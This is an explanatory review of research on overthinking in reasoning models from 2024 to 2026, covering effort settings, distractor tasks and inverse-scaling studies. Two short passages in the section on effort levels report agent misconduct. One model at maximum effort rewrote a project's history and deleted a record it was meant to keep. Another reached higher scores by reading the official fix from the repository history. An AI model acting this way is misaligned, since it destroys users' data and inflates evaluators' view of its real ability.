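# Does longer reasoning still make AI models less accurate? The record from o1 to the models of 2026

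## What is overthinking, and what sets how long a reasoning model thinks?

Overthinking is reasoning that continues past the point where it is useful. The term applies to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made this approach popular, and it is now standard in new models. More intermediate text usually improves the answers, but in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built a set of tasks on which it made them worse. It is hard to judge whether later models still lose accuracy in this way without knowing what the extra text is for and how users and testers control its length.

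### Between the question and the answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A conventional model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first produces a reasoning trace, which Raschka (2026) describes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* as an intermediate response that works through the task step by step. Raschka adds that people shouldn't take "reasoning" literally, any more than the "neural" in "neural network".

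The tokens in the trace are called reasoning tokens. The model does another round of calculation to produce each one, so the length of the trace is a rough measure of test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering rather than during training. OpenAI hides the raw trace from developers but bills its tokens as output, and says a response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them.

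Longer traces help because each new token can build on the ones before it. The model can split a problem into parts, try a second approach when the first fails, and catch mistakes before answering. DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model only for the format and correctness of its responses, and according to Raschka, this was enough for the model to start backtracking and correcting itself.

Reasoning makes models much more accurate on suitable problems. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 32.1% to 58.3% correct on a set of hard games, logic and algorithm problems, and competition mathematics, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B rose from 18.9% to 55.5%. The set favours reasoning somewhat, because it includes only tasks on which a small reasoning model beat a far larger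 non-reasoning one by more than ten points, but nobody disputes that reasoning generally helps on such problems.

A model can also spend more computation by sampling many answers and taking a vote, or by searching over partial solutions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates these methods from lengthening a single trace because they fail in different ways. A single trace provides no alternative answers, so if the model misreads the question at the start, it can recover only by correcting itself later in the same trace. Gema and colleagues studied this single-trace case.

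### Wasted tokens and spoiled answers

The complaint that o1-like models overthink goes back to *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study from Tencent's AI lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. When asked for the sum of 2 and 3, the o1-like models used on average about twenty times as many tokens as conventional models (1,953% more) to reach the same answer. One of them, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, gave 13 separate solutions in a 901-token response. The first solution was correct and took 39 tokens. Later ones counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, and redid it in binary and in Roman numerals.

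To see how common this was, the authors split each response into "solutions", stretches of text that each contain an explicit answer. They used three sets of mathematics problems, ranging from elementary word problems (ASDIV) to high-school competition questions (MATH500). A revised version of the paper covers DeepSeek-R1 as well as QwQ. When a response contained the right answer, the first solution had it in more than 92% of cases. QwQ averaged slightly more solutions on ASDIV (3.5) than on the harder MATH500 (3.2), although its MATH500 responses were about three times as long.

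Chen and colleagues measure this with what they call outcome efficiency. For each question, they divide the number of tokens up to the first correct solution by the number of tokens in the whole response, or score the question as zero if no solution is correct. They then average the scores. The response about 2 plus 3 gets 39/901, or 4.3%. On MATH500, QwQ scored 52.3% and R1 51.0%, so by this measure roughly half of the text did not help reach a correct answer.

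Outcome efficiency gives a response credit if any solution in it is correct, even if the model later drops that solution for a wrong one. It therefore detects wasted reasoning, but it doesn't distinguish cases where the model abandoned a correct answer from cases where it only checked that answer too often.

The researchers' attempt to reduce overthinking also suggests that the extra text was wasted. They trained QwQ to prefer its own shorter correct responses, trimmed to the first correct solution plus one check. On MATH500, average length fell from 2,408 tokens to 1,331, while accuracy slipped from 93.0% to 92.8%. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition with 30 problems, the score fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one problem. If the discarded text had been ruining many answers, cutting it should have raised the scores noticeably, but neither score rose. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+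 Thoughts* (2025), a later benchmark paper, uses "overthinking" in the same sense, for tokens that bring little or no gain in performance.

Overthinking of this kind wastes the user's money and time but leaves the answer right, whereas harmful overthinking turns a right answer into a wrong one. The two are easy to confuse because a benchmark can penalise both in a single score. Aggarwal and colleagues also assembled a set of simple questions, such as the length in centimetres of a one-metre steel rod. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 97.4% of them correctly without reasoning and 99.3% with it, using an average of 706 reasoning tokens. Accuracy had little room to improve, since most of the questions had passed a filter that required another model to answer them correctly eight times out of eight. The benchmark's main score for this set, however, counts an answer only if it is correct and stays under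 a token limit, and averages the results over limits of up to 1,000 tokens. On that score, Sonnet 4 drops from 97.4 to 71.3 when reasoning is on. Someone who saw only this drop could easily report a loss of accuracy, when the model had become slightly more accurate but used many more tokens.

Inverse scaling means that performance falls as some resource grows. Researchers first used the term for model size, after finding that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, for example by repeating popular falsehoods. Gema and colleagues applied the term to test-time compute, and distinguished their work from earlier studies that treated overthinking as an efficiency problem.

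Harmful overthinking can occur without inverse scaling, because the first concerns a single answer and the second concerns an average. If longer reasoning repairs ten answers out of a hundred and spoils four, the score still rises by six points. Inverse scaling appears only when longer reasoning spoils more answers than it repairs. A score can also be non-monotonic, rising over part of the range of effort and falling over another part. Hariri and colleagues point out that "scaling" refers only to how performance varies with the budget and does not imply that it always rises.

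### The controls on length

Much of the variation in reasoning length comes from the model. On the simple questions from Aggarwal and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 averaged 235 reasoning tokens, while Mistral's Magistral Small averaged 3,303. Developers also offer controls over reasoning length, which have changed a good deal since 2024.

**OpenAI.** The o-series models, including o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini, had three effort settings (low, medium and high), and Gema and colleagues found no way to switch their reasoning off. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for developers, GPT-5.1 introduced the setting "none", and later models added "xhigh" above high. There is now also a "max" setting. Not every model accepts every value. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI recommends for most reasoning work, rejects "none". *Reasoning*, the manual page for a testing tool from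 the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that the GPT-5.6 models treat the setting as a ceiling, so even at a high setting they may produce no reasoning tokens on an easy prompt.

**Anthropic.** Claude models up to the 4.5 generation accepted a reasoning budget in tokens. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* gives the minimum as 1,024 tokens and describes the budget as a target, so the model may use much less. Claude Opus 4.6 introduced adaptive thinking, in which the length of the reasoning depends on the model's assessment of the task, along with four effort settings. Models numbered 4.7 and above reject token budgets. There are now five effort levels (low, medium, high, xhigh and max), which users of the Claude app can choose from a menu, as Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* explains. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 have no option to turn reasoning off.

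Google's Gemini 2.5 had a thinking budget in tokens. Gemini 3 replaced it with named levels. These run from minimal to high on the smaller Flash models and from low to high on the Pro models, whose reasoning is always on. The UK AISI page lists low, medium and high for Gemini 4 Argon, with medium as the default.

**DeepSeek's** early reasoning models had no effort scale. Its current models have a non-thinking mode and a thinking mode, which is on by default. The documented settings for thinking mode are low, high and max, but UK AISI reports that DeepSeek's servers currently run "low" requests to V4 Pro at high effort. If so, a test comparing low with high there would run both at high effort. For the newer V4.1 Flash, the hosting company Tinfoil lists none, low, high, xhigh and max.

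Models are harder to compare now that testers choose a named effort level instead of a token budget. In 2025, a tester could ask two Claude models for 4,096 tokens of reasoning each and get at least a rough match. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the newer setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and the same level can stand for different amounts of reasoning. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model tends to reason more per turn than Opus 5 at the same setting, especially at the top two levels. Lower settings also lead Claude to make fewer calls to outside tools such as search, so in a test with tools, a gap in results between low and max effort may have little to do with the length of the reasoning. Results at several effort levels are still informative about a single model, particularly if the tester reports the tokens used, but they are weaker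 evidence about reasoning length than the 2025 experiments were.

The cleanest baseline for measuring whether reasoning makes a model less accurate is the same model answering the same question without reasoning, but several of the strongest current models can no longer be run that way.

Anthropic also uses the word "overthinking" in its advice, mostly to mean waste. It suggested lowering Opus 4.6 from high to medium effort if the model overthinks, because deeper reasoning can add cost and delay on simpler problems. It warns that max effort can lead Opus 4.7 to overthink some structured-output tasks, but doesn't say whether the answers get worse or only slower.

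### The main releases, 2024 to 2026

- **September 2024:** OpenAI's o1.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek-R1, which appeared about four months after o1 with a published training recipe.
- **February to May 2025:** Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Gemini 2.5 Pro (March), o3 and o4-mini (April), and Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (May). All of these except Gemini were in the main experiments of Gema and colleagues, alongside R1.
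- **August 7, 2025:** GPT-5, which could answer quickly or reason at length depending on the request. 9to5Mac dates GPT-5.1 to November and GPT-5.2 to December of that year.
- **November 2025:** Gemini 3 Pro.
- **February 5, 2026:** Claude Opus 4.6, by the date in The Tech Outlook.
- **June 9, 2026:** Claude Fable 5, the first model of Anthropic's top "Mythos" class for general use, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).
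- **July 2026:** GPT-5.6, in three sizes, each with five or six effort settings by Raschka's count.
- **September 2026:** GPT-6 Astra, whose test results The Next Web (2026) covered on September 4.
- **November 2026:** Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* presents as the company's most capable generally available model for technical work.
- **Current in early December 2026:** Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 (in versions named Argon and Carbon), and DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash.

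## How can a study show that longer reasoning causes errors?

Models write more on hard questions and also get more of them wrong, so comparing long answers with short ones makes longer reasoning look harmful even if it isn't. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, ran R1-32B, an open-weight DeepSeek model, on competition mathematics problems without controlling length. It got 71.9% right when it wrote fewer than 4,000 tokens and 44.7% right when it wrote more than 12,000. But 78% of the answers above 8,000 tokens were to problems from the two hardest levels. To show that length itself causes errors, researchers have to change the length and keep everything else the same, which is difficult because the model determines the length as it writes the answer.

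### How the 2025 study varied length

Gema and colleagues tested nine models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; and the open-weight Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. All nine answered the same questions under two conditions, and the Claude and OpenAI models also went through a third.

In the first condition, controlled overthinking, the researchers requested a given amount of reasoning. For Claude and the open-weight models, the prompt contained a budget of 0 to 16,384 tokens, a keyword such as "think harder" or "ultrathink", and the instruction "YOU MUST USE ALL OF YOUR THINKING TOKENS". At a budget of 0, the researchers switched off Claude's reasoning and gave the open-weight models an empty, already closed reasoning trace. For OpenAI's models, they used each of the three effort settings. They ran every question three times at each budget, grouped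 the answers by requested budget, and plotted each group's average accuracy against its actual average reasoning length.

In natural overthinking, the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis without mentioning a budget. The researchers collected five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and averaged the accuracy at each rank across all questions. Each question contributes one answer to every rank, so hard questions can't make up a larger share of the longest answers than of the shortest.

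Cautioned overthinking again used budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, with three repetitions each, but the prompt dropped the keywords and told the model that it didn't need to use the whole budget. This helps to check whether the insistent wording of the controlled prompt caused any loss of accuracy.

Gema and colleagues call a trend "inverse" if accuracy falls by more than 2% and the confidence intervals (the margins of error around each average) do not overlap. For one task, which asks for a number instead of a choice, they use root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between prediction and truth, and require it to rise by more than 0.05. They call smaller changes "flat" and larger changes with overlapping intervals "noisy".

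This test is fairly strict for the accuracy results. The 95% intervals of two independent, equally precise estimates separate only if the gap between the estimates is at least about 2.8 times the gap's standard error, which happens by chance about once in 180 comparisons. The RMSE results are less clear because the researchers describe the error bars as 95% intervals in the graph captions but as standard errors in the appendix. If the labels are based on standard errors, chance alone would separate two points about one time in six.

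Giving each curve a single label also hides its shape. In the controlled condition, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on logic puzzles rose, fell and recovered as its reasoning got longer, but the summary table lists that trend as positive.

The choice of tasks also affects what a study can show. Gema and colleagues designed or picked their main tasks to expose losses in accuracy, and they found no inverse scaling on four standard sets of school arithmetic problems. Their results can establish that longer reasoning sometimes reduces accuracy, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

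### Confusion as a rival explanation

The trend rule guards against noise, but it can't rule out that something else, such as confusion, makes answers both long and wrong. Suppose a model misreads a question on one attempt, reasons for thousands of tokens without making progress, and answers wrongly. On another attempt, it reads the same question correctly and immediately gives the right answer. Long answers would then be wrong more often, even though cutting them short would not have made them correct.

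Ranking answers by length does not rule this out. Suppose a model misreads the question in 10% of its attempts, at random. When it misreads, it writes more than usual and gets the answer wrong; otherwise it is always right. Length causes none of these errors. With five answers per question, however, the shortest answers are almost 100% correct, the second-longest about 92%, and the longest only 59%, because most of the misread attempts are the longest of their five. Even a steep fall in accuracy in the natural condition is therefore compatible with longer reasoning having no effect.

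Assigning reasoning budgets is a much better way to test for cause. The researchers chose the budgets in advance and used every budget on every question, so attempts that would have gone wrong anyway should be equally common at each budget. Answers at the same budget still vary in length, and the confused ones may well be the longest, but the graphs average over that variation. If accuracy falls by more than chance would explain as the requested budget rises, the request caused the fall.

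The request may have done so in ways other than lengthening the reasoning. A bigger budget came with a stronger keyword, and a model told to "ultrathink" about an apple and an orange might treat the question as harder than it looks. The step from 0 to 1,024 tokens changes even more, since it also turns reasoning on and replaces the prompt. Gema and colleagues also found only a modest correlation between requested and actual reasoning length, so where accuracy stayed flat, the model may not have reasoned for much longer.

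In the cautioned condition, all three Claude models still lost accuracy on counting questions that contained irrelevant mathematics, so the instruction to use every token can't fully explain that loss. But the prompt still included the budget, which could have influenced how the models approached the questions.

When the conditions disagree, the controlled result should count for more. On the logic puzzles, all nine models did worse in their longer answers in the natural condition, but none got an inverse label in the controlled condition. Gema and colleagues suggest that an explicit budget may discourage aimless exploration, but the same pattern would appear if confusion led models both to reason longer and to make more errors.

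### Longer answers that are less consistent

Some of the same researchers later looked at what kind of errors models make when they reason for longer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally collected at least 30 answers to each question and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. The researchers then define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from scatter, with both sums taken over all questions:

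error-incoherence = sum of variance / sum of error

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

The Brier score, one of the error measures they use, is a simple example. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A model that always picks the same wrong option has an error of 2, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that picks the right option nine times out of ten, and the same wrong option otherwise, has an average error of only 0.2, but 0.18 of that is variance, so its incoherence is 0.9. A model that is rarely wrong can therefore have high incoherence. The main results use a different measure, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between probability distributions, but the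 researchers report similar patterns with each measure.

Hägele and colleagues controlled for question difficulty by splitting the answers to each question at that question's median length. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the longer half was substantially more incoherent, both for the closed models they tested and for Qwen3. They found the same on SWE-bench, in which models repair real software and unit tests check the result, when they split the attempts by number of actions. But accuracy barely differed between the two halves on either benchmark, even though attempts in which the model gets confused should tend to run longer and so lower the longer half's accuracy.

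On GPQA, by contrast, larger assigned budgets raised accuracy, and they slightly lowered incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If length itself made answers inconsistent, larger budgets should have raised incoherence. Something else that varies between attempts, such as how uncertain the model is, probably explains much of the gap between the long and short halves. GPQA was not designed to make long reasoning fail, so these results don't contradict the losses in the 2025 study, but they are a good reason not to treat natural length as a substitute for assigned length.

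Whether errors come from bias or variance also affects what users can do about them. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's probabilities over several answers to the same GPQA question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. Asking again therefore helps with mistakes that vary from answer to answer, but not with a mistake the model makes every time.

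### Answers that change within a trace

Confusion is a weaker explanation if the model had the right answer partway through and then dropped it. Two studies from 2026 looked for such cases by making models answer before they had finished reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues tested R1-32B and s1-32B, another open-weight model of the same size, using a technique called budget forcing. If a model tried to stop reasoning before it reached a set token budget, they appended the word "Wait"; once it reached the budget, they ended its reasoning and made it answer. They repeated this at 32 budgets, from 500 to 16,000 tokens. The questions included 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA.

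R1-32B's accuracy on AIME rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. Its accuracy on GPQA Diamond peaked at 55.6% at 10,000 tokens and ended at 53.1%. s1-32B's accuracy on AIME rose from 24.8% to 47.6% and ended at 45.8%. Accuracy peaked sooner on easier problems. On the MATH-500 set, the best budget for R1-32B was about 1,000 tokens at the lowest difficulty level and 7,500 at the highest. These late losses are small compared with the earlier gains. R1-32B's 0.9-point drop on AIME equals about half a problem out of 60.

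The researchers call a change from a right answer to a wrong one a negative flip. They read 80 of R1-32B's negative flips by hand. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In another 16, it tried a different approach and made a mistake. In the other 10, the output had degraded, for example into repetition. On one combinatorics problem, R1-32B had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens, it had rechecked the boundary cases and changed the answer to 198.

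Their overall flip counts are harder to trust than the accuracy curves and the cases read by hand. Zhou and colleagues report that negative flips (from right to wrong) overtake positive ones (from wrong to right) at around 7,000 tokens, by 60 to 55, and lead by 83 to 11 at 16,000. According to the table's caption, each row covers all flips from that budget up to 16,000 tokens. If so, the counts could not grow as the starting budget rises, and the last row would have to be zero. The counts also conflict with the accuracy scores. If negative flips outnumbered positive ones after 8,000 tokens, accuracy would have to fall, but it rose by two points between 8,000 and 12,000.

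Budget forcing controls length far more tightly than a request in the prompt does, but inserting "Wait" may also suggest to the model that its answer is wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked at 312 answers in which R1-32B passed 8,000 tokens without forcing, and found accuracy similar to that of forced answers of similar length. These unforced answers were mostly to the hard problems mentioned at the start of this section, so this check also can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. The researchers say that establishing the cause of overthinking would take further controlled experiments.

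Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, avoided the nudge by leaving the reasoning as the model wrote it. They cut finished traces at line breaks and made the model answer from each partial trace, starting with no reasoning. When a partial trace already gave the right answer, they counted the extra reasoning as "verbose" overthinking, their name for the wasteful kind, if the full trace was also right, and as harmful if the full trace ended in a wrong answer.

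Caldarella and colleagues mostly tested models that reason about images, but they also ran Qwen3 and InternS1 on text alone. The table gives their results as percentages of all questions.

| Model and test | Correct with no reasoning | Correct with full trace | Correct if stopped at first right answer | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
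| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 |

No user could get the scores in the fourth column, because stopping at the first right answer requires knowing the answer. Some early right answers may also be luck. On a question with four options, a model that makes a fresh guess at four points in its trace has a 68% chance of picking the right option at least once. Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck can't be the main explanation, since harmful overthinking was more common on image questions where the model had to write its own answer (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%). Blind guesses are also unlikely to be right on AIME, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. But a model considering several candidates could still produce the right number at one point without having settled on it.

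The researchers also tried a rule that doesn't require knowing the right answer. It stops the model once its answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps. On the image tests, requiring five unchanged steps cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% and the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. A likely reason is that stopping early kept some traces from recovering a right answer they had lost. Although these models did abandon correct answers, continuing to reason still made them more accurate on average.

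### Tasks that higher effort loses

Developers of the leading closed models hide the reasoning traces, so outside researchers can't cut them up and mostly have to compare effort settings instead. In October 2026, Sun, Kwon and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, Together AI and Cornell University published such a comparison, *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* They tested the three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna), Claude Sonnet 5, and four open-weight models (GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash).

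Each model attempted every AIME 2026 problem ten times and every GPQA Diamond question four times. The other two benchmarks test agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks, and the researchers took 44 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. To save money, they ran each agent task once per effort level and left out the "max" setting for the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

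Higher effort usually helped. On AIME, seven of the eight models got their best score at the highest level tested, although one of them scored the same at the level below. But models also failed tasks that they had solved with less effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to xhigh effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but lost eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73. All eight models lost at least one Terminal-Bench task between their lowest and highest levels.

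Losses like these would appear by chance even if higher effort never made a model less likely to solve a task. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each task at low effort and an 85% chance at high effort, and it tries 100 tasks once at each level. If the results are independent, it will on average solve 12 tasks at low effort that it fails at high effort (100 × 0.80 × 0.15), and 17 tasks at high effort that it fails at low effort (100 × 0.20 × 0.85).

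The number of tasks lost by chance depends on how difficulty varies across tasks. Say the model always solves 70 of the 100 tasks, and its chance of solving each of the other 30 rises from one third to one half at higher effort. The totals again average 80 and 85, but the model fails an average of only five tasks that it solved at lower effort. Researchers have to run the same tasks several times at the same effort level to find out how many losses to expect by chance from a real model.

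GPT-5.6 Sol's result could easily be due to chance. Thirteen tasks changed from solved to failed or the reverse, splitting eight to five. If effort made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur 58% of the time. Sun and colleagues write that the reversals occur "at rates comparable to chance" and don't present them as proof that high effort makes a task harder to solve.

They also analysed published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs at each level. Here they counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Between high and xhigh, Claude Sonnet 5 lost 12 tasks and gained 7, so its total fell from 90 solved to 85. By the same calculation, chance would produce a split this uneven about 36% of the time.

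The DeepSWE data allow a more useful comparison, because Sun and colleagues used them to estimate how often a model succeeds if it gets a second try after failing. If high effort caused failures on many tasks that low effort can solve, one try at each level should beat two tries at high effort. It didn't for any of the five models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 79.9% of tasks with two tries at xhigh and 76.8% with one at low and one at xhigh. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 64.2% and 59.0%. More effort could still do real damage on a few tasks, but not on enough of them to outweigh its general benefit.

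Agents can also fail tests for reasons that have little to do with the quality of their reasoning. Terminal-Bench tasks have time limits, and SWE-Bench Pro's scoring rule counts a correct repair as a failure if it cost more than $5. Runs at high effort tend to be slower and more expensive, so they are more likely to hit these limits. Extra work can also break something the test checks. On one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 at maximum effort rewrote a project's history and deleted a record it was supposed to preserve, while its lower-effort run passed.

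Accuracy gains from higher reasoning effort can be just as misleading. The original SWE-Bench Pro tasks come with each project's history, which may contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model scored 59.1% at both levels.

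## Does longer reasoning make models fall for irrelevant details?

Some of the clearest losses in accuracy in the 2025 study by Gema and colleagues came on questions a young child could answer. One prompt begins "You have an apple and an orange", but you don't know what variety either of them is. A friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious apple and a Navel orange. The question is how many fruits you have.

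The answer is 2, because there are two fruits whatever their varieties. The riddle is a distractor, meaning text that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. It mentions the same two fruits as the question and includes a number to calculate with. With little or no reasoning, all the models in the study answered such questions almost perfectly.

### Counting with one to five distractors

Gema and colleagues generated two sets of 2,500 questions like this one, with 500 questions for each number of distractors from one to five. Each prompt names two items, presents the distractors, and then asks how many items there are, so the answer is always 2. In the set called Misleading Math, the distractors are invented statements with numbers in them, such as the probability that a cat and a dog have particular weights. In Misleading Python, they are pieces of code, such as loops, that suggest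 other ways of counting. The researchers had in mind practical situations such as a search tool returning loosely related documents or a user pasting in too much background.

The table shows how accuracy changed as reasoning got longer, either at the researchers' request (controlled) or by the model's own choice (natural).

| Model | Misleading Math, controlled | Misleading Math, natural | Misleading Python, controlled | Misleading Python, natural |
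|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Nearly 100% to about 85–90% | Similar fall | Nearly 100% to about 80% | Smaller fall |
| DeepSeek R1 | Little change | 70% to 30% with five distractors | Little change | Little change |
| OpenAI o3 | Stable | Stable or slightly down | Up | Up with one distractor, unclear with more |

Opus 4's losses are too large to be noise. It answered 500 questions three times at each combination of reasoning budget and number of distractors, so the standard error of each average is about one to two percentage points. On Misleading Math, accuracy also kept falling as the reasoning got longer, so the loss did not come only from switching reasoning on. Together with the Claude models' losses in the cautioned condition, this is good evidence that asking these models for more reasoning caused errors.

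The evidence on R1 is weaker, even though the fall in its accuracy, from 70% to 30%, is the steepest in the table. That fall appears only when answers to the same question are ranked by length, so the longer answers may come from attempts that were already going wrong. Assigning a reasoning budget can give the opposite result. On Misleading Math, the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B rose with the assigned budget but fell with reasoning length when the model set its own.

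o3 resisted the mathematical distractors, but it also tended to write shorter traces on them than Opus 4 and R1 did, which may be part of the reason. On Misleading Python, it had lower accuracy overall and improved as the effort setting went up.

Adding distractors made the models' reasoning longer and their answers less accurate, although the question was no harder with five distractors than with one. Gema and colleagues conclude that models estimate difficulty differently from people, and that the complicated framing misleads the models.

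### From the right answer back to the riddle

The reasoning traces show how a model can miss such an easy answer. According to Gema and colleagues, the model first gets caught up in the irrelevant details, then considers the simple answer, but returns to the details and ends with a wrong conclusion. They saw this in both conditions.

Other researchers saw something similar when they cut reasoning traces short and found right answers that the models later abandoned. In a competition problem, a model may have good reason to doubt its first answer, and rechecking often helps. Here the model only has to count the apple and the orange, so once it has done that, further reasoning can only confirm the answer or replace it with a wrong one.

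The models also tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. Gema and colleagues point out that this may be desirable. In most school problems, every number matters, and a user who mentions a detail usually has a reason for doing so. A model that quickly dismissed details that looked unnecessary would do better on Misleading Math, but it might overlook a real condition in other problems. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to find a use for each detail, even an irrelevant one.

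Irrelevant text alone is not enough to cause the loss. The study found no inverse scaling on four arithmetic sets, including GSM-IC, which consists of school problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Those problems still require some arithmetic to reach the right answer, whereas in the counting questions the only things to calculate with are in the distractors.

### Trivial questions that look like famous paradoxes

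Gema and colleagues suspected that models had learned to expect a complicated solution whenever a question was framed in certain ways, such as a probability puzzle. To test this, they wrote trivial questions that resemble well-known paradoxes. One is based on the Birthday Paradox, which says that in a group of only 23 people, there is about a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday. The question describes a room of people, gives the 50.7% chance, and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. Google DeepMind had put a question of this kind on a recruitment page in February 2025 to screen out applicants' use of language models.

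The set has 812 questions: 92 have no added distractors, and 180 each have one, three, five or seven. Opus 4 and R1 both lost accuracy as their assigned reasoning budgets grew. For R1, this is better evidence that longer reasoning does harm than the steep fall on Misleading Math, because the researchers set the budgets. In the traces, the models typically began by comparing the problem to a particular paradox, then tried to apply that paradox's solution.

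Adding distractors in the controlled condition tended to raise accuracy on this set, most of all for o3, which is the opposite of what happened on Misleading Math. The researchers suggest that the distractors make the paradox harder to recognise. When o3 recognises it, the model attempts the complex solution and gets the trivial question wrong, so hiding the framing among other puzzles makes o3 more likely to answer the question it was given. If so, o3's errors came from matching the prompt to a memorised problem, and the current training of such models may reward recognising a known problem more than reading the question.

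For o3, this explanation is inferred from the scores, since OpenAI hides the model's raw reasoning traces. Adding distractors also makes the prompt longer and changes its overall subject, and either change might affect how o3 answers. A cleaner test would reword the paradox to make it unfamiliar and change nothing else. In the natural condition, o3's long answers were about as accurate as its short ones, so its weakness on these questions seems to depend more on the framing than on how long it reasons.

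### Which details do the most damage

Later work supports the idea that distractors are most harmful when they suggest another way to answer. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) kept each problem the same and changed only the surrounding text. They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on word problems, chains of linked facts, and analogies with a hidden rule.

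Distractors that resembled the target problem lowered accuracy on the word problems, where they suggested a different operation, and especially on the analogies, where they suggested a different rule. Similar distractors did not lower accuracy on the chains of facts, because the model could tell from the names in the question which chain to follow. Mixing up the text lowered accuracy more than most added tasks or distractions did. When the researchers shuffled the sentences of the target word problem among those of the distractors, average accuracy fell from 89.5% to 55.1%. They did not vary reasoning length, so their results help explain why the riddle about the apple and the orange is distracting, but not why longer reasoning would make it more so.

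### Longer prompts and realistic noise

The counting questions are artificial. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) instead added irrelevant material to 11 existing benchmarks. These cover questions about retrieved documents; problems in mathematics, science and logic; tests of social bias and other aspects of alignment; and customer-service tasks that require tools. They tested seven reasoning models: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, an updated DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and three smaller open-weight models.

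They used three types of distractor:

- a random document
- a random chat history
- a "hard negative", which resembles the question in topic and style but doesn't help to answer it

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote many of the hard negatives. The researchers used a language model to check that the distractors neither changed the correct answer nor gave it away. They discarded 2.7% of the examples, which left 2,766 questions for each condition. Most distractors were over 12,000 tokens long.

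All seven models did worse with every type of distractor. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with random chats, and 48.0 with hard negatives. Lee and colleagues report a fall of up to 80%. That figure comes from a small Llama model trained on R1's outputs, whose average fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives.

These averages are harmonic means, which give the lowest scores much more weight than an ordinary average. The Llama model's score on one customer-service benchmark fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which pulls down its whole average. An ordinary average of the same 11 scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ordinary average falls from 80.2 to 57.0. The loss is still large, but it varies greatly by benchmark. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 84% to 33% on questions that require combining several documents,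 but only from 87.7% to 83.2% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition.

Lee and colleagues cite the wrong score to support their claim that random text alone makes models misaligned. They cite Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 94.0% to 60.5% on BBQ, a test of social bias, but their results table gives 60.5% as the score with hard negatives. The score was 90.0% with random documents and 84.0% with random chats.

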